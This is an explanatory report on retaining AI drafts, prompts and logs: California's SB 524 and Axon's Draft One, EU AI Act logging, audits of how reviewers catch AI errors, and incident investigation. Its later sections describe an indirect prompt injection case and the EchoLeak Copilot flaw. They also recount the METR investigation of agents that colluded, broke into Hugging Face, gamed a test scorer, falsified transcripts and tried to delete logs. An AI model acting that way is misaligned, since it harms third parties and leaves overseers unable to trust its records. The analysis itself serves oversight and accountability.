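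The same thing can happen with Draft One. An officer previewing a draft can have the tool make it shorter or longer, or rewrite it with details the officer adds. The law seems to mean the first version, but the last version before the officer starts editing is the one needed to tell the officer's words from the software's. A rule requiring agencies to keep both would give them little more to store, since each is at most a page or two of text.

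A saved draft also won't help catch errors that the officer left unchanged unless someone compares it with the recording. Kevin Little, a defence lawyer in Fresno, told KVPR that the law was a step in the right direction but not a true remedy, and that in his experience AI tools tend to support their users' agendas. If the tool and the officer share a bias, the draft and the report will agree, and comparing the two will give false reassurance.

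### The arguments over the bill

The California Public Defenders Association sponsored SB 524, arguing mainly on due process grounds that judges, juries and defendants should know who wrote a document on which someone's liberty may depend. Kate Chatfield, the association's executive director, said in *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* (Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín) that police narratives too often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors or biases. Senator Arreguín, who wrote the bill, presented it as a way to let police keep using AI under closer control. The Prosecutors Alliance of California also supported it.

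The California Police Chiefs Association and PORAC opposed the bill. In objections reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, PORAC feared that a disclosure on every page would make courts think the report was less reliable, and that defence lawyers would exploit this even if the officer had checked every word. That may well happen, but it is an objection to the disclosure rather than to keeping drafts. A saved draft could help the officer by showing how much they had corrected.

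PORAC also objected that the definition of AI was broad enough to include spell-checkers. This objection was weak because the July version of the bill already covered only tools that draft or enhance police narratives. PORAC's complaint about the cost of retaining "all drafts" was out of date, since that version required only the first draft to be kept. The enacted law provides for the state to reimburse local agencies if a state commission finds that the law has imposed costs on them.

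PORAC made a stronger point when it warned that an officer who accidentally failed to save a draft could face discipline or be accused of falsifying a report. An officer who has to copy a draft by hand before closing a window will sometimes forget. Having the software save drafts automatically would solve this problem, but accounts differed in 2025 on whether Draft One could do so. The public defenders told the committee that Draft One could already do everything the bill required with only a change of settings. EFF, which supported the same bill, wrote that month that Draft One could not comply because Axon had designed it not to keep drafts.

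EFF was right about the drafts. The Fresno police department was one of the first in the state to adopt Draft One. After the bill became law, a department spokesperson told KVPR that the tool already produced the required audit trail, but that the department was still working with its vendor on how to store the first draft. PORAC said it was pleased that legislators had narrowed the bill.

### The retention feature that Axon built

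Axon scheduled a feature that saves original drafts for release in December 2025, about two months after the governor signed the law. Axon writes in its manual that the feature supports new legislation on keeping AI drafts. It is available only to US law enforcement. Once a department switches it on, staff with permission can download the drafts as plain text, labeled as AI-generated, with information about the user and the recording.

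The feature is off by default because Axon does not want to store drafts automatically before a department has updated its policies and retention schedules. That is sensible in states that do not require drafts to be kept. But a California department that uses Draft One without turning the feature on will breach the law with its first report, unless its officers save the drafts in some other way.

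The software saves only the AI's unedited version, as the officer saw it before inserting it into the report. The manual does not make clear which version this is if the officer has asked for a longer or shorter one first. The text on either side of the saved draft gets less protection:

| Material | Does Draft One save it? |
|---|---|
| Notes the officer types or dictates before the draft | No, but the audit trail shows whether there were any |
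| The AI's unedited draft | Yes, if the department has switched the feature on |
| Edited versions on the way to the report | No |
| Deliberate errors that some departments add to test whether officers are reading | No, they are left out of the saved draft |
| The submitted report | Yes, in Axon's records system or in another company's |

The most serious gap in the record is the officer's notes, which SB 524 does not require departments to keep. Suppose the suspect threatens the officer in a saved draft, but no threat is audible in the recording. If the audit trail shows that the officer supplied no notes, the software must have misheard or invented the threat. If the officer did supply notes, the threat could have come from the officer or the software, and the draft can't show which. The manual encourages officers to treat these notes as an informal memo "for your eyes only", which Draft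 One will work into the narrative. An officer could therefore put a false claim in the notes and get it back in a draft labelled AI-generated.

The audit trail is better in some respects than the one EFF described. It records the officer's name, the recordings, the type of incident and the seriousness of the charge. It also shows if an officer who was blocked from using Draft One for one type of incident then entered a different type to get a draft. Because it records when someone downloads or deletes a saved draft or changes the retention settings, a department could hardly lose its drafts without leaving a record of how it happened.

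### When a report outlives its draft

Some of Axon's deletion settings could put a department in breach of SB 524 even with the feature switched on. For departments that use Draft One inside Axon's evidence system, a second setting deletes each draft when the department's schedule deletes the recording it drew on. If the draft drew on several recordings, it is deleted with the last of them. But SB 524 requires departments to keep the draft for as long as the official report. If a department kept the footage of a minor incident for two years and the report for seven, this setting would delete the draft five years too early.

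Axon warns about this in the manual and says that departments that have to keep reports longer than footage should leave the setting off and retain all the drafts indefinitely. Staff cannot delete these drafts individually, and the software can only delete them along with the footage. A Californian department therefore has to choose between a setting that may delete drafts too soon and one that never deletes them. The law permits keeping drafts indefinitely, but this is hard to reconcile with rules that limit how long an organisation may hold personal data.

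When a department expunges a report in Axon's own records system, the software also deletes the draft, which matches the law. If a court order seals an incident, the software hides the draft but keeps it. A partial seal is riskier because redacting part of a narrative deletes the whole original draft, while the rest of the report remains. In its manual, Axon advises departments that want to keep the draft to download it first. A clerk who didn't know this could carry out a court order correctly and still put the department in breach of the law.

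Even a department that does all of this correctly may no longer have the recording when someone needs the draft. A defence lawyer could then see that the officer had changed "into his waistband" to "toward his waistband", but could not hear what anyone said at the time.

### Compliance in 2026 and other states

Little is publicly known about how well California's agencies are complying. The law does not require them to report to anyone, and EFF has said it will monitor them itself.

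Agencies can avoid the issue by not using the tools. San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order issued the day before the law took effect, does not authorise any generative AI program for writing police reports. The department issued the order because the law requires every agency to have a policy, whether or not it uses AI.

*Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) examines AI laws that affect police in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah, and mentions draft retention only in its summary of California's laws. Utah passed a law on AI police reports before California did. According to EFF, Utah's law requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification that the report is accurate. A Utah defendant will therefore learn that AI helped write the report, but the law does not give them a draft to compare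 it with.

EFF expected many more states to legislate in 2026. In August, Wyoming still had no law requiring the original AI draft to be kept after an officer edited it, although police in Casper, Evanston and Sheridan were testing AI tools. Nachbar told Fedore that he would want the unedited draft to compare with the finished report. Gay Woodhouse, a former Wyoming attorney general, agreed from a prosecutor's perspective. She thought police should preserve both the draft and the evidence behind it, because disclosing everything is easier than defending a case in which something was hidden.

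Janoski (2026) reported in November, in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*, that the sponsors of a New Jersey bill on police AI wanted to understand how police use the technology before settling on safeguards. New York legislators were considering rules later that month, and the defence lawyers quoted in Wooten (2026), *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*, were mainly worried about undisclosed use. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refuses to accept any police narrative written with AI.

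### The EU AI Act requires logs

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used in recruitment, education and migration. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, list record-keeping under Article 12 among the requirements that a provider has to meet before putting such a system on the market. Three articles matter here:

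- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 places the same minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, again for logs under its control.

Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month period. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

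A log can meet these requirements without containing any draft text, because Article 12 is about events. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For a tool that drafts letters, a provider could plausibly do that by recording the time of each request, the user, the model version and any errors. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. Because the legislators specified input data only there, the article is hard to read as imposing a general duty to save inputs and outputs.

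Article 12 does not clearly require providers to save the text their systems produce, but there is an argument that it does. It requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and if that purpose is to produce text, a log without the text traces very little. A cautious provider might save outputs for that reason.

Many providers will also depend on another company's model. Punzi and colleagues studied a recruitment system that uses third-party models to read applications, score candidates and draw up shortlists. The company that builds such a system is responsible for complying with the Act, even though it may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. It can save the text it sends to the model and the text it gets back, but documenting what happened inside the model is much harder.

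In the benefits case, a log like this would be much less useful than a draft. The Act classifies systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but a tool that only words the letters might not qualify. Even if the officer's tool were covered, its log could lawfully have been deleted eight months before the claimant appealed. If the log had survived, it might be no more informative than Copilot's audit log.

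### California's rule for employers

California's employment regulations come closer to requiring employers to keep the text itself. Since October 1, 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years. The term covers data used in or resulting from a system that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. If a manager asks an AI tool to assess a job applicant and relies on the answer, the rule seems to cover both the applicant's details and the assessment. The rule does not mention drafts, but an earlier version of the assessment also results from the system, and the definition is not limited to final versions.

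Employers will probably argue about which tools the rule covers. It excludes ordinary word-processing software that makes no employment decision, so a tool that only polishes a rejection letter may be exempt, while one that suggests the reasons for rejection is not. The same chatbot can do both in a single conversation. Keeping the whole exchange for four years would be simpler than separating the two kinds of output in order to delete the first.

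## What saved drafts show about human review

California's SB 524 requires police to keep an AI tool's first draft so that someone can later compare it with the signed report. Comparing many drafts with their final versions can also show how often people catch the AI's mistakes. The most detailed studies come from medicine, where tools called ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which a clinician then edits and signs.

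### Comparing a draft with the signed text

An auditor begins by using software to mark every word inserted, deleted or replaced between the draft and the final text. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre. They found 1,804 changes and grouped them into 713 edited passages, because a changed word often means little outside its sentence. Forty percent of the passages involved tests, procedures or orders, and 27 percent involved medication. One clinician corrected a dose of the drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg. Only 7 percent of the passages involved tone or the degree of certainty. The researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their figures don't measure how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged.

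The next step is to attribute each passage. In the benefits case, the software would mark 12 words as the officer's and the other 388 as the tool's. But an error in the tool's text may have come from the officer, who could have typed the wrong income into a prompt. A person's own additions can also be hard to check. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 consultations for which an AI scribe had drafted the notes. It estimated that over 45 percent of the notes had at least one edit that the scribe's input did not support. Many of those edits may be correct, since a doctor sees things that a microphone can't record. An auditor could attribute them to the clinician but might be unable to verify them.

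Finally, the auditor checks whether the reviewer caught the draft's errors, which means comparing the draft with the file as well as with the letter. For a single fact, such as the claimant's income, there are four possible results:

| AI draft | Signed letter | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The officer caught the error |
| Wrong | Wrong | The officer missed the error, as in the benefits case |
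| Right | Wrong | The officer introduced an error |
| Right | Right | There was no error to catch, so the auditor learns nothing about the review |

An auditor with only the file and the letter could see that the income was wrong, but not whether the officer had missed an error in the draft or introduced one. If the income was right, the auditor could not tell whether the officer had corrected it. With the drafts, the auditor can calculate a catch rate, the share of draft errors that officers corrected before signing.

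Omissions are harder to audit. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, points out that a lawyer can look up a citation in a draft, but nothing in the draft points to a case the tool left out. If the tool had left out the claimant's housing costs and the officer had not noticed, the draft and the letter would match, and the auditor would have to go through the file to find the gap.

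### Why the share of words changed misleads

Checking drafts against files is slow, so overseers may measure the amount of editing instead. The usual measure is the share of the draft's words that a person changed. In the benefits case, this is 12 of 400 words, or 3 percent.

The percentage of words changed can mislead because it counts every word the same. Correcting the income from $2,900 to $2,090 changes one word, or 0.25 percent of the draft, so an officer who made only that correction would seem to have done almost nothing, despite having done the most important part of the review. If the officer instead restyled a hundred words and missed the income error, the score would be 25 percent, and the claimant would still be wrongly refused.

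More elaborate measures have a similar weakness. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) planted errors in clinical notes and found that ROUGE, a standard score for how much wording two texts share, barely changed. One error changed the heading of a patient's current problem to "History of" that problem, which could lead the next doctor to think it was over. Clinicians also make small edits that change a note's meaning, such as changing "due to" to "likely due to", which turns a finding into a suspicion. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced parts of an AI draft, they added hedging more often than they removed it.

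Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCopilot*, tried to fix this by giving factual corrections more weight than surface changes. Their measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the time people spent editing, compared with 0.59 for a plain count of changed characters. This is an improvement, but editing time measures effort, and the benefits officer could have spent ten minutes on the letter's tone.

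People also edit for reasons that have little to do with errors. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British GPs who use scribes. Of these, 41 percent said they corrected nearly all of the generated documentation, while 16 percent said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Taste presumably explains some of this gap. Outside pressure may also contribute, since clinicians in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported putting more effort into their corrections. A reviewer who changes few words could therefore be careless, or could be careful and not mind the tool's style.

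### Draft One's minimum-change setting

Axon lets police departments that use Draft One require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of a draft's words. The software either blocks a report that falls short or warns the officer. Deleted words count towards the minimum, and so do words that the officer has only moved. Text that the officer types in place of a bracketed placeholder also counts, but deleting the placeholder does not.

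If the benefits agency used the 10 percent setting, its officer would have to change 40 words instead of 12. The officer could make up the difference by moving a 28-word sentence to another paragraph, without correcting the income.

Axon intends the setting to make officers read and revise their drafts, and having to edit the text probably does make some of them read it. But the setting also forces officers with accurate drafts to change them, and each needless change could introduce a mistake. It also makes the share of words changed even less useful to an auditor, because officers who have to change 10 percent of a draft may change 11 percent only to meet the requirement.

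Draft One has another optional check, which is better in principle because it tests whether the officer noticed something specific. The software inserts absurd sentences into the draft and blocks the report until the officer has removed them all. In one of Axon's examples, a spy network is "a group of highly trained squirrels". Removing these sentences does not count towards the minimum change. However, an officer who only skims the draft can catch an absurd sentence and still miss a plausible error, such as a statement that a suspect reached into his waistband when he only reached toward it. Plausible false sentences would be a better test, but if an officer partly rewrote one and the software no longer recognised it, it could end up in a real police report.

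### How many errors reviewers catch

Researchers can plant plausible errors more safely in an experiment. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in text they reviewed. They caught omissions about as often as false statements. If benefits officers did no better, about two-thirds or more of the errors in their AI drafts would reach claimants.

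Reviewers did better in an experiment at a hospital in Seoul. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 test cases, first by hand and then by editing an AI draft. The drafts cut the median writing time from 69.5 seconds to 32. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one invented procedure, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the invented procedure, and the least experienced left it in. That is encouraging, but one invented procedure is far too few to estimate how often reviewers catch such errors.

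The omissions in Seoul may not have mattered much. The researchers looked for the same items in the notes that the physicians had written by hand, and 21 of those 36 notes also left them out. An auditor who counted every missing detail as an error would hold the AI draft to a higher standard than physicians meet when they write the notes themselves.

Song and colleagues also had three other physicians rate the notes without knowing which had been edited. On average, they rated the edited notes as more concise than the untouched drafts, but less complete and slightly less correct (4.38 out of 5, against 4.45). The raters agreed poorly about correctness, so that difference may mean little. But editing can make a draft worse, and nobody could discover this without the original draft.

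Warnings help reviewers catch only some errors. *CARE* (2026) tested software that flags suspect sentences and likely omissions in AI summaries of medical documents. With the flags on screen, three clinicians removed or rewrote 56 percent of the invented sentences. The most favourable figure comes from speech recognition, an older technology. According to *For the record*, a review of voice tools in healthcare, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. These errors are often garbled words, which may be easier to notice than a fluent but false sentence.

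Evidence from real work is harder to interpret because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, collected 146,681 patient messages, each with the AI's draft reply and the reply a Stanford clinician sent. Their AI checker found an average of 0.27 errors in the drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians seem to filter out bad drafts. Yet some subtle clinical errors were more common in the drafts they used, perhaps because such errors don't make a reply look bad.

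The checker examined the drafts rather than the sent replies, so clinicians may have corrected some of these errors before sending. The checker was also not very reliable. In a test on 100 messages, a physician found errors in 57 drafts, while the better version of the checker found errors in 36.

The Stanford comparison was possible only because the hospital had also kept the discarded drafts. An agency that saved only the drafts behind its signed letters would lose those its officers read and rejected, which are some of the best evidence that the officers were paying attention. But an unused draft was not necessarily rejected. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 percent of the AI's drafts, but the system also wrote drafts for messages that nobody answered.

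Reviewers' reports on their own work are less complete than saved drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. The physicians could report only the errors they noticed, but an auditor mainly needs to know about the ones they missed.

The catch rates in these studies range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, and they come from different tasks and kinds of error. A benefits agency could not reasonably assume that any of them applies to its own officers. It would have to measure how well those officers review AI drafts.

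### How large a sample an audit needs

A random sample can reveal uncorrected AI errors without a check of every decision. Suppose 1 percent of the agency's decisions contain an AI error that nobody corrected. The chance that a randomly chosen decision has no such error is 0.99, so the chance that 300 of them all have none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A random sample of 300 therefore has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error, and will include three on average. The sample has to come from all AI-assisted decisions, not just those under appeal, because many claimants who received a wrong letter will not have noticed the error.

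This calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognised only a third, as the more successful reviewers did in the study by Biro and colleagues, the chance of finding at least one error would drop to about 63 percent. They would need a sample of about 900 to bring it back to 95 percent.

The error rate that reviewers report also depends heavily on what they count as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one error in 31.3 percent of the 565 resulting notes. They then had an AI model review a sample of the suspected errors twice. When told to reject any that it could defensibly explain away, the model confirmed 9.3 percent. Under a lenient instruction, it confirmed 79 percent of the same sample. This is less of a problem for an income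 figure, which either matches the file or doesn't. But auditors who judge whether a letter fairly summarises the reasons for a refusal should write down their standard first and keep to it. Otherwise, an apparent improvement from one year to the next might only mean that the auditors had become more lenient.

An AI model could check far more than 300 decisions, but it would tend to overlook omissions. In their work on AI judges, Fox and colleagues gave several AI checkers pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one flaw, and measured how well each checker told them apart, with 0.5 being no better than chance. The checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. They did better if they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the most sensitive version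 still flagged only 37 percent of the notes with an omission.

Auditors could get a good estimate of how many wrong letters go out from the letters and the files alone, but they would need the drafts to see why that number is low or high. Suppose they find three wrong letters among the 300. If the drafts contained 12 errors, the officers caught nine, or 75 percent, but if the drafts contained only those three, the officers caught none. The letters are equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the agency may be relying entirely on the tool. If the provider then replaced the model with a worse one, its errors could reach claimants uncorrected.

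A sample of 300 would still give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. With nine of 12 errors caught, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 91 percent. That is precise enough to tell whether review is working at all, but not to rank officers.

### What an agency can learn without drafts

The agency can correct the benefits refusal without the drafts, which matter more for tracing the error's source and finding other letters with the same error. The agency may be able to find those letters without the drafts too. If it holds incomes in a database, software could compare the figure in every letter with the one on file and find all the wrong figures, whoever introduced them. This would be more thorough than working from the drafts and would avoid storing them. It would not work nearly as well for non-numerical errors, such as a misdescription of the claimant's disability.

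The agency could also measure its catch rate without keeping any drafts from real cases. It could give its officers 20 invented claims with planted errors and count how many of the errors they catch. The auditors would know where the errors were, and no claimant's data would be involved. But officers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, and the test would not identify any real claimants who received wrong letters.

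Saved drafts are also easy to misuse against the people who signed them, because neither an unedited draft nor a missed error proves that the reviewer didn't read the text. In Seoul, at least 43 of the 50 drafts contained none of the omissions or inventions the researchers were looking for, so a careful physician could have signed many of them unchanged. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues were there to review the text and still missed most of the errors. The third draft in the benefits case can therefore show that the officer's review did not catch the wrong income, but not that the officer failed to read the letter.

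A pattern would be stronger evidence. If an officer had signed 50 letters without correcting any of the errors in their drafts, the agency would know that the officer's signature was not protecting claimants from the tool's mistakes. It might not know whether the officer was skipping the review or did not know how to check a draft against the file.

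## What saved prompts and logs show after an incident

An incident investigation starts from one known harm and works back to its causes, whereas an audit samples many decisions to estimate how often reviewers miss errors. In the benefits case, the investigator might need only the three prompts, the three drafts and the claimant's file. When an AI agent has caused the harm, the investigator also has to find out what the agent did, what instructions it had, and which files and web pages it read beforehand. An activity log records all of this, usually along with the model's reasoning traces.

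### Three types of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows an approach from aviation, where investigators trace the causes of a pilot's slip back to how the airline is run. It sorts the causes of AI incidents into three types and lists the records that can test for each. The framework was written for agents but also works for a drafting tool.

| Type of cause | What it covers | Possible example in the benefits case | Records that test it |
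|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the software that connects the model to users and tools | An update made the tool worse at copying numbers | System prompt, logs of the connecting software, technical documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factor | The task, tools and information the model had at the time | The officer typed $2,900 into a prompt | User prompts, files and web pages the model received, details of its tools |
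| Cognitive error | A flaw in how the model took in information, interpreted it, chose what to do or did it | The tool received $2,090 and wrote $2,900 | Reasoning traces, outputs and actions |

Reasoning traces, outputs and timestamps can help test all three types. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" for flaws that an observer can see in an agent's behaviour, and the term does not imply that the model has a mind.

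An error often has several causes. Suppose the income was on a blurred scan, the tool misread it, and the software never compared the letter with the agency's database. The agency could get better scans, try another model or add an automatic check. If the investigator concluded only that the AI had made a mistake, the agency might change the model and do nothing about the scans or the missing check.

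Ezell and colleagues list user prompts and outside information only as ways to test for contextual factors. An investigator also needs them to recognise a cognitive error. For example, if a model wrote $2,900, the investigator would need to see that its input said $2,090 to know that it had misread the figure.

System factors are the hardest to establish from a single case. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Even with all its own records, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. To show that an update caused the wrong income, the benefits agency would need the tool's change log and other letters from before and after the update.

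### What to keep, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it. Each entry should carry a timestamp, location data, anonymised identifiers for the user and session, and an identifier for the model or component. For each tool an agent uses, the records should also show what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned and how the agent got access. They also recommend that developers maintain a change log for every model version.

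Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep full logs for an initial period, as Anthropic does for 30 days, and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. Developers could keep logs longer from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases. Routine incident reports would include only redacted logs, since full logs can expose personal data, but investigators could ask for the full versions. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible under zero data retention.

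Extending the retention period works only if someone notices the harm before the logs expire, and monitoring software often misses it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. A log kept for 30 days, or for the EU AI Act's six-month minimum, would be deleted before the benefits appeal, so the agency would have to recognise in advance that refusing benefits is a riskier use and set a longer period.

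### An agent that follows hidden instructions

Suppose the benefits officer asks an AI agent to look up a claimant's pay dates on an employer's website. The page contains instructions, invisible to human readers, for AI agents to email the file they are working on to an outside address. The agent emails the claimant's file, then gives the officer the correct pay dates. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

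With the full activity log, an investigator can work backwards from the email. The officer's prompt asked only for pay dates, and the page text the model received contains the hidden instruction. In the next entries, the model writes a plan to send the file and then sends it. The surrounding software's log shows whether a filter checked the page. From these records, the investigator can conclude that the instruction came from the page rather than the officer, that any filter failed, and that the agent had email access it did not need for this task. Running the task many times with and without the hidden text would strengthen the conclusion. The investigator could not learn from the log who planted the text, or why the model's training had left it open to such instructions.

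With only an audit trail, the investigator might learn that the agent opened the page at 2:10 and emailed an attachment from the officer's account at 2:11. The timing suggests that text on the page caused the agent to send the email, but the officer could also have asked the agent to send the file, and can't prove that they didn't. The investigator could visit the page, but its owner may have removed the text by then.

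If the final output is all that survives, the investigator has a correct list of pay dates and no sign that anything went wrong. The agency's email server might still have a record of the message. Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with conventional records, work outwards from there, and analyse the model itself only as a last resort, because there is no reliable method for doing so.

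EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make Copilot disclose a user's private data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or had recognized that they weren't and complied anyway. The two explanations might call for different fixes. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces to tell which was right.

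In the invented case, the link between instruction and action is obvious because the hidden text describes exactly what the agent then did. The link would be much less obvious if the agent had read 50 pages and none of them mentioned email. Staeves and colleagues think that linking an AI system's actions to a user's input requires new forensic techniques. Without that link, it is hard to hold a person responsible for what an agent did.

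### Which evidence is usually missing

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue that how much an investigator can conclude depends mainly on access. They imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, which can examine the model and its training data, traces the behaviour to tampered training examples with high confidence. The firm has the prompts, the logs and the documents the assistant consulted, but not the model, so it can reconstruct much of what happened and rule out some causes with medium confidence. A regulator who sees only the outputs can show that the assistant behaved harmfully, but not why.

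These confidence levels come from an invented case, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their procedure on a set of real investigations. The levels may also be too low for what a firm's own logs can prove. The benefits agency would be in the firm's position and could find out whether the officer had typed $2,900 without examining the model.

The evidence closest to the event tends to disappear first. The model's internal calculations may last only until the next request. The context window, the complete text the model received, is usually lost too unless the software logged it. The documents a tool searches last longer, but people keep adding to them and changing them. The model and its training data last longest, but they usually stay with the developer. The organisation that first sees the harm therefore often has no access to the model or its training data, and it has the other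 evidence only if it set up logging beforehand.

An agency that saves only what its officers type may save too little. The benefits officer might have typed "draft the refusal letter", and the software then added the claimant's file, a template and the system prompt. The figure the model received would be in the added text. To trace the error, the agency would need the whole context window, or at least an exact copy of the file as it was that day.

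Organisational records matter too. Sidhu and colleagues want investigators to have documents showing who approved a system, what safeguards it had and how staff could raise concerns. They found no standard requirements for monitoring AI systems or reporting incidents, so the surviving evidence varies between organisations. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases don't contain activity logs. Researchers can use them to count and classify incidents, but seldom to explain them.

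Rerunning the model can't reliably replace a missing log, because outputs vary and the provider may have changed the model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a verifiable, timestamped record that links each output to the model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Copilot's audit log already records the model version, but an outside investigator would have to rely on Microsoft for its accuracy.

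### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, all with reasoning traces, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

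METR concluded from these records that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

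Hugging Face could not have established this motive from its own records. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it reconstructed the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. A log of an intruder's actions does not contain the intruder's prompts or reasoning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI realised its own models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

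OpenAI first gave METR about 80 selected transcripts and then about 200 more, which together covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. METR measured the coverage by picking messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. At METR's request, OpenAI then ran a simple search for every transcript that mentioned the agents' main message board and found about 1,200, some of which METR already had. With this larger set, METR could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that sent them, and six more to a likely author. METR learned only at this stage that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

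Even the larger set had gaps:

- **Missing activity.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's work, often because the agent's computing environment had been reset. METR estimates that it had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the message board.
- **Missing times.** The transcripts did not give the time of each action. METR estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to check the clock.
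- **False entries.** At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
- **No access to the main model.** About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. METR could not rerun it to see how it would have behaved in other circumstances.

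The agents wrote the false entries to mislead the test's automated scorer, and METR rarely found them trying to deceive people. Some also tried to delete logs stored in their own environments, but OpenAI's transcripts did not depend on those logs. An agency's activity log would be much weaker evidence if the agent stored it than if the agency kept it where the agent could not change it.

METR could say a lot about what Ezell and colleagues call contextual factors and cognitive errors, but little about what they call system factors. OpenAI had limited the investigation to certain dates and seven questions, none of which covered how training had produced the behaviour or why the safeguards had failed. Before the investigation, METR had called for outside investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It got nearly complete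 transcripts and the interviews, but could not run the main model or search the training data.

OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report. METR believes the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Some commenters on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that an investigation is not independent if the company can redact the report and refuse access next time. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. OpenAI's own account covers a longer period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate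 its key findings. But as long as only the developer holds the logs, it largely decides who can check its account of an incident.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

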